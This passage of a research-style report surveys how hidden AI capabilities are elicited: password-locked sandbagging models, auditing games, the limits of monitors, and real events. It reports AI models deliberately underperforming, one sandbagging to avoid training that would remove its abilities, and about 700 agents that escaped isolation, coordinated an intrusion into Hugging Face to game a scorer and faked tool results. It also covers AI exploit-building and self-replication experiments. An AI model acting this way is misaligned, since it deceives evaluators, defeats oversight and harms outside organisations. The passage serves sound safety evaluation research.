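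recovery rate = (score after elicitation − score without password) ÷ (score with password − score without password)

If a model scores 10% without the password, 50% with it and 45% after elicitation, testers have recovered 35 of the 40 hidden percentage points, or about 88%.

Greenblatt and colleagues mainly used fine-tuning, on models of about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When they had good demonstrations to train on, the results depended on the type of task:

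- For writing code and solving mathematics problems, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability.
- For multiple-choice questions, it took a few hundred. Each example teaches the model less, because the answer is a single letter.
- For explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, a few demonstrations helped a lot, but scores stayed well below the level with the password.

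The quality of the demonstrations also mattered. When they came from a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's early tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude. A developer testing the world's most capable model has no stronger model to provide demonstrations.

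Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct answer and no demonstrations. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and code criticism if the locked model already gave some correct answers. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated a model that was very bad at the subject and so rarely produced a correct answer to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered nothing.

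Training a model in one subject often unlocked its hidden abilities in others. After training on 512 demonstrations from a single subject, models usually did about as well as if the demonstrations had come from every subject, even when each subject had its own password. Training on a subject in which the model's ability had never been hidden was much less effective.

These experiments provide little evidence about prompting. Greenblatt and colleagues made no special effort to train their models to resist it, and considered the models poorly suited to testing it.

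### Prompting against fine-tuning in an auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods directly in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. They used password-locked models, as had Greenblatt and colleagues, and Hofstätter and colleagues in *The Elicitation Game* (2025), but ran the experiment as a contest between two teams, most of whose members worked at UK AISI.

The red team prepared five models, two of which hid abilities. Cedar hid them on many kinds of task, while Oak hid them only on hacking exercises from InterCode. The other three models were harmless, although two had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion, such as switching languages mid-reasoning. The blue team had to work out which models were hiding something. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and use probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's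 internal activity. It then had another 80 hours when it could also fine-tune the models.

The blue team classified one model in five correctly in the first phase, and two in five after fine-tuning. In the first phase, it judged only Cedar safe to deploy and strongly suspected all three harmless models. One of those was a small Llama model padded to look bigger. The team expected a model of that apparent size to perform better, so it found ordinary mistakes suspicious.

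Fine-tuning was much better than prompting at recovering the hidden abilities:

| Method | Oak (hid hacking only) | Cedar (hid many abilities) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Gained 8 points on hacking | Gained less than two harmless models did |
| Training on one correct example of the task | Gained 35 points on hacking | Exceeded its score with the password |
| Training on an example of a different task | Not effective | Usually effective |
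| Training the model not to refuse | No gain | No gain |

The 35-point gain comes from an analysis after the game, because the blue team ran out of time to train any model on the hacking tasks. The password raised Oak's hacking score by only 13 points, so the other 22 must come from something other than recovering what the password unlocked. The training may have taught Oak something new or brought out ability that the password did not. The blue team's method also kept whichever stage of training gave the best test score, which inflates the result slightly.

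Harmless models sometimes improved as well. One gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which helped convince the blue team that it had been hiding something. Training on a correct example is therefore a good way to raise a score that is too low, but it doesn't reliably show why the score was low. That is mostly not a problem when the only question is whether the gap between two domains is real, as long as the model is trained this way in both.

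The last two rows of the table matter for uneven profiles. A model like Oak would look weak at hacking and normal at everything else. Neither training it on replication tasks nor removing its refusals would uncover the hidden hacking skill, so a version of a model without refusal training can still score below its real ability.

### How far planted abilities resemble natural gaps

A password lock is a simple rule that researchers added on purpose. Natural gaps can have many causes, and Greenblatt and colleagues expect some to be harder to close. In most of their experiments, the locked model learned the good answers it gave with the password from another version of the same base model, which had been specially trained for the task. This may have made the hidden skill easier to bring out than a natural one. When they trained small models from scratch with the lock already in place, unlocking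 them took two to four times as much data.

The comparison also leaves out tools and scaffolds. A password can only reveal what the right prompt would have revealed. An agent that fails at replication because its scaffold cuts off important output is more like GPT-4o on InterCode, where better scaffolding accounted for most of the difference.

One demonstration was enough to unlock coding ability, but persuasion did not significantly improve when Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned open models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations. Those models may have had no hidden persuasive ability, or successful conversations may make poor demonstrations. Experiments with planted abilities can't settle this because they have mostly used tasks with clear correct answers.

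Training also has practical limits. UK AISI's summary of the game, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, warns that training on demonstrations may not be feasible for messy, open-ended tasks where perfect performance is hard to demonstrate. Outside testers often lack the access they would need. Reinforcement learning doesn't require demonstrations, but the model has to succeed occasionally before testers can reward it. If no model has ever completed a late-stage replication task, testers may have no successful AI run to copy and nothing to reward. They could write a demonstration by hand or reward partial progress, but the evidence from planted abilities shows little about how well that would work. Training is therefore least reliable for the very low scores that people most want to check.

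### Whether models hide abilities without being told to

UK AISI reports that models asked to sandbag can do worse on dangerous tasks while doing as well as before on harmless ones, which would make their capability profile look uneven. Even open models several generations behind the frontier could do this subtly. UK AISI's automated monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder, because capable models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks. Detection is therefore weakest in the domains where models already score badly.

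There is much less evidence that models deliberately underperform spontaneously. UK AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 transcripts from its past tests and found none in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it intended to underperform. In a few cases, a model noticed that it was being tested and acted differently. If the transcripts were a random sample and the monitor missed nothing, finding no cases would put the true rate below about 0.1%. But a model could underperform on purpose without writing down its intention, and UK AISI acknowledges that its monitor would not catch that.

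METR also found no sandbagging in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Finding none in 81 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%, and METR's monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples in an earlier test. METR had better evidence in the model's scores, which fitted both the trend from earlier models and OpenAI's own expectations. If the model had been hiding a lot of ability, its scores would probably have fallen below both.

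In the more recent reports on cheating, models were caught trying to inflate their scores rather than lower them. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed more worrying tendencies. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

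*Propensities Please* (October 2026) tested whether a model would sandbag if it had a reason to. The researchers fine-tuned an open model, Kimi K2.6, and gave it data analysis questions. In the scenario, any model with more than ten correct answers would undergo training to remove its ability to sabotage research, which would also make it much less capable. The model had already answered ten correctly, so it had to get the next one wrong to stay in use. The researchers conclude that a model might sandbag when it believes oversight is effective. This is evidence of a tendency in a constructed situation, after special training, and they don't claim that the model sandbags on any real test.

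Other research looks for sandbagging in the answers themselves. Psychologists who suspect that a patient is faking memory loss sometimes use a multiple-choice test. Someone who is guessing should get about a quarter of four-option questions right. A score of 10 out of 100 would happen by chance less than one time in a thousand, so a patient who scores that low probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

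*Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tested small models that had been told to underperform and found that they tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers. In a follow-up study, *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), Llama-3-8B, for example, chose option E or F about 58% of the time. Such a pattern could itself be a warning sign, but only on multiple-choice tests. On a capture-the-flag task, the chance of guessing the flag is practically zero, so a model that finds the flag and withholds it gets the same score as one that can't find it.

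## What AI systems have done outside tests

Testers decide how much elicitation a model gets in a test, but once the model is in use, its users decide, and some of them are attackers. They write their own prompts, build their own scaffolds and spend what they can afford. If one of them gets a model to do something that tests had indicated it couldn't do, the tests missed an ability, and one well-documented case is enough to show this.

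A lack of cases shows much less. Suppose that n people try to cause some harm with a model, that each has a chance p of succeeding, and that each success has a chance r of becoming public:

chance of no public case = (1 − p × r)ⁿ

If ten people try, each with a 20% chance of success, and half of all successes become public, there will be no public case about 35% of the time. For most dangerous abilities, nobody knows how many people try, how likely they are to succeed, or what share of successes become public. Failed attempts rarely become public, so nobody can calculate a success rate from real events to compare with a test score.

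### What Claude Mythos Preview did to real software

Hacking has by far the best record of real use, mostly because of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and initially gave only to selected organisations. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's staff used it in the month before the announcement. It found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Engineers with no security training asked it for a way to take over a program remotely and had a working exploit by the next morning.

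The staff worked on isolated copies of the software, so these weren't attacks. But unlike in an exercise, nobody knew the answers in advance.

The scaffold simply prompted the model to find a vulnerability, assigned each copy a different file, and had another copy check the results. Anthropic also compared Mythos with an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, on exploiting flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos for this, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If so, general progress produced a dangerous skill, but this doesn't show whether it produced others too.

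Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding flaws from exploiting them. To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Some of the scores came from developers' own reports, so unequal elicitation could explain part of the lead, but the Firefox comparison also suggests that Mythos is ahead. Epoch AI also found that some comparisons in which Mythos looked no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had used an early, weaker version of Mythos.

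The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits for partners to search their software, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with equal funding. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had already scanned their code with several AI systems. Mythos found one minor flaw in that code and raised four false alarms.

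The totals are also hard to check. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities. After five months, the security company VulnCheck could not reconcile Anthropic's public records with its claim that 421 findings had been fixed.

### The model or the system around it

Some security researchers argue that the system around the model matters more than the model. Fort makes this case in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, on behalf of AISLE, a company that sells its own bug-finding system. Fort isolated the code relevant to flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models. All eight spotted a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, but only one fully worked out the much subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

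The perfect score on FreeBSD is less impressive than it looks. Fort later showed six models the repaired code, three times each, and they reported a vulnerability in 12 of the 18 runs. A model that nearly always answers "yes" can catch every real flaw without being able to tell flawed code from safe code. Fort replies that a good system filters out the false alarms, which is fair, but the small models haven't shown that they can do the filtering.

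David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, set a harder task. They gave three models the whole file containing each of six flaws linked to Mythos, and counted an attempt as successful only if the model found that particular flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, a Claude model in 1 and Kimi K2 in none. The paper calls the Claude model Opus 4.7 but lists the identifier of the much older Opus 4.

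Kimi K2 was also in Fort's test, where it found the FreeBSD flaw in the isolated function. In the other test, which gave it the whole file, it missed the flaw in all three attempts. The two tests may have used different versions of Kimi K2, but the most likely explanation is that the flaw was much easier to find once someone had picked out the right few lines.

This doesn't show that only Mythos could have found the flaws. David and Gervais did not run Mythos in their setup, and they limited each stage to 20 turns and 15 minutes. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Three failed attempts by another model are weak evidence that it would fail in a search of that size.

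The benefit of a better system also seems to depend on the model. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had four models search a real codebase whose flaws were not yet public, first with a minimal prompt, then with a detailed prompt and a map of how the program's functions call each other. The table shows the change in the number of flaws found, weighted by severity.

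| Model | Change with better prompt and context |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, a small open model | +86% |
| GLM-5.1, a mid-tier open model | +36% |
| Composer-2.5, a strong low-cost model | +20% |
| GPT-5.5, a frontier model | +2% |

With only two runs per setup, the 2% is indistinguishable from zero. The result suggests that a basic setup understates the abilities of weak models more than those of strong ones, at least for finding flaws and for this kind of help. The result doesn't cover exploitation, and GPT-5.5 might have gained more from a different tool.

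No single setup found all 265 confirmed flaws, and the best model's two runs together found 60%. A second search with a different system would therefore probably find something new even if the first system were better. This could explain another of AISLE's arguments, which is that its system found three more vulnerabilities in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished scanning it.

Mozilla changed both the model and the scaffold it used to find bugs in Firefox. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, according to PPC Land. Mozilla then built its own scaffold, in which the model writes and runs test cases to check whether the bugs it suspects are real. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos had found 271 of them. Mozilla credits both better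 models and better scaffolding, and says that each new model improved the whole process. Because Mozilla didn't give the old and new models equal time on the same files, no one can tell from these results how much each change contributed.

The two sides are partly talking about different steps, finding flaws and building exploits. Fort accepts that Mythos stands out in building complicated exploits, which is where Anthropic's evidence is strongest. Finding flaws seems to depend much more on how widely and cheaply someone searches. Elicitation could therefore greatly change performance on one step and barely change it on the other, even when a hacking score combines the two.

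### What many agents did together

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark, a large group of agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research investigated. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and about 700 joined the attack.

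Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They looked for a way to fool the automatic scorer instead, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

The agents shared what they learned. When one discovered a weakness in Hugging Face and another reproduced it, hundreds dropped other work to join in. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

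Ordinary tests don't measure what agents can gain by communicating. The usual pass@k calculation treats attempts as independent, so each attempt has to rediscover whatever the others found. If agents can communicate, one agent's discovery can help all of them. The number of cooperating agents is therefore another factor in how much capability is elicited, and in this case the agents cooperated without any tester intending it.

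The size of the effect is unknown, because nobody reran the same agents without the message board. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read the records. The model made mistakes, and the investigators warn that its summaries may exaggerate how impressive and coordinated the agents were. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had faked.

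Anthropic disclosed the same month that three of its models had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during internal testing, according to Common Dreams. Such incidents show what models can do with a developer's resources. An ordinary subscriber would not have the budgets that let some of OpenAI's agents run for days, or be able to run GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking safeguards off, as OpenAI did.

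Attackers use AI too, but the public record of their use is less complete. In *5 Takes on Mythos*, foxphilip writes that the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes state-level actors using AI in partly autonomous cyberattacks.

### Political chatbots in ordinary use

A UK AISI survey found that about 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot to look for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 general election. In randomised trials, UK AISI found that discussing political issues with a chatbot increased people's knowledge roughly as much as searching the internet did.

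That is reassuring about ordinary use, but it is not a test of persuasion, because the participants wanted information. The models that beat expert debaters and fundraisers in experiments had instructions to persuade. A chatbot can match a search engine when it answers questions and still be very persuasive when told to argue for one side.

The effects of a real campaign would also be hard to detect. If 13% of voters each had a conversation that made them 10 percentage points more likely to support a policy, overall support would rise by 1.3 points. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, and many other things change opinions during a campaign.

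The closest thing to field evidence from 2026 is probably the eight-week experiment in which a covertly slanted chatbot moved opinion by about 1 point. No one seems to have published an estimate of how many votes chatbots changed in any 2026 election, so evidence from real use hasn't confirmed or contradicted the large effects found in persuasion experiments.

### Self-replication has stayed in the laboratory

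As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly documented case of an AI model copying itself between machines outside a controlled experiment. In May, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly said he knew of nobody who had done it in the wild with a locally run language model, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. In October, Anthropic stated that fully autonomous self-replicating AI did not yet exist, according to 24 Chasa's *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса*, a Bulgarian news report. This evidence is thin, as neither statement came from a systematic search of infected computers.

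In laboratory tests, though, AI agents have quickly become better at self-replication. The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves* describes an experiment by the safety group Palisade Research in which agents broke into another computer, copied a model's weights to it and started a working replica. Frontier models' success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year. Palisade says the rise closely tracks improvements in hacking and coding, as we would expect if replication depends largely on those skills.

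Palisade measured the 81% under easy conditions. It told the agents which machines to attack, and those machines had weak defences. Closed models such as Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so they installed a copy of an open model, Qwen, instead. The test therefore shows that closed models can carry out the steps of replication, but not that they can copy themselves.

A prototype AI-driven worm from the University of Toronto and its partners ran on a small open model and had to choose its own targets. Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026) reports that over 15 week-long runs, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines on an isolated network of 33 with known weaknesses. Only 44% of its attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded, but many copies working in parallel made up for the failures. As with the Hugging Face agents,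 a single agent's success rate would have been a poor guide to what the group could do.

In October, Anthropic showed how hardware can limit replication. GLM-5.2, a very large open model, installed a smaller model on all eight machines of a simplified network in four of five trials, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. GLM-5.2 itself ran on a separate server because it was too big for the target machines. Smaller models could set themselves up on many kinds of hardware but couldn't complete the whole sequence.

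Elicitation also affected performance here. According to 24 Chasa, success on the tasks rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when Anthropic gave new copies of the model a record of what earlier copies had done. That is an increase in log-odds of 0.6 to 1.9, with no change to the model's weights. Anthropic expects small models could match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026.

### Whether real events show the same uneven profile

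Dangerous capabilities also seem uneven in real events, but in a different order from the test scores. Persuasion stands out in tests because AI beats human experts at it, whereas hacking stands out in real events. Outside tests, persuasion has hardly any measurable record, and replication has none. If test scores and real events both simply reflected the models' skills, the two orders should be more similar.

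Much of the difference probably comes from who tries and what others can see:

| | Hacking | Persuasion | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is known to be trying hard | Software companies, AI developers and attackers | Mostly researchers; the number of covert campaigns is unknown | Mostly researchers in closed networks |
| What a success leaves behind | A flaw or break-in that others can check | A small change in opinion with many possible causes | Large file transfers and a running copy |
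| Who might keep it quiet | Attackers, and victims worried about their reputation | The campaign | The attacker |
| Access to the strongest models | Through the developer, often with safeguards | Through the developer | None for copying their weights, unless someone steals them |

The gap is wider because Anthropic and its partners had a legitimate reason to spend heavily on finding flaws and a reason to publicise what they found, while nobody has a comparable reason to release a self-replicating model. Criminals may not want one either, since ordinary malware has copied itself for decades and is far smaller. O'Reilly points out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new infection would be very noticeable.

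The last row of the table matters most for separability. A closed frontier model with all the skills needed to replicate still could not copy itself without obtaining its own weights. For now, real-world replication would require open models, which are less capable, and machines large enough to run them. These obstacles provide some protection, but they could disappear without models gaining any new skill, if weights were stolen or a capable model could run on cheaper hardware.

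The lack of known cases would be better evidence if more people were looking. According to TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says*, a worm of this kind would leave a recognisable trace because it would have to send files of several gigabytes to each newly infected device. If network operators searched for such transfers and reported finding none, it would be unlikely that replicating models were already spreading widely, but this would not show whether a model could replicate if someone seriously tried to get it to.
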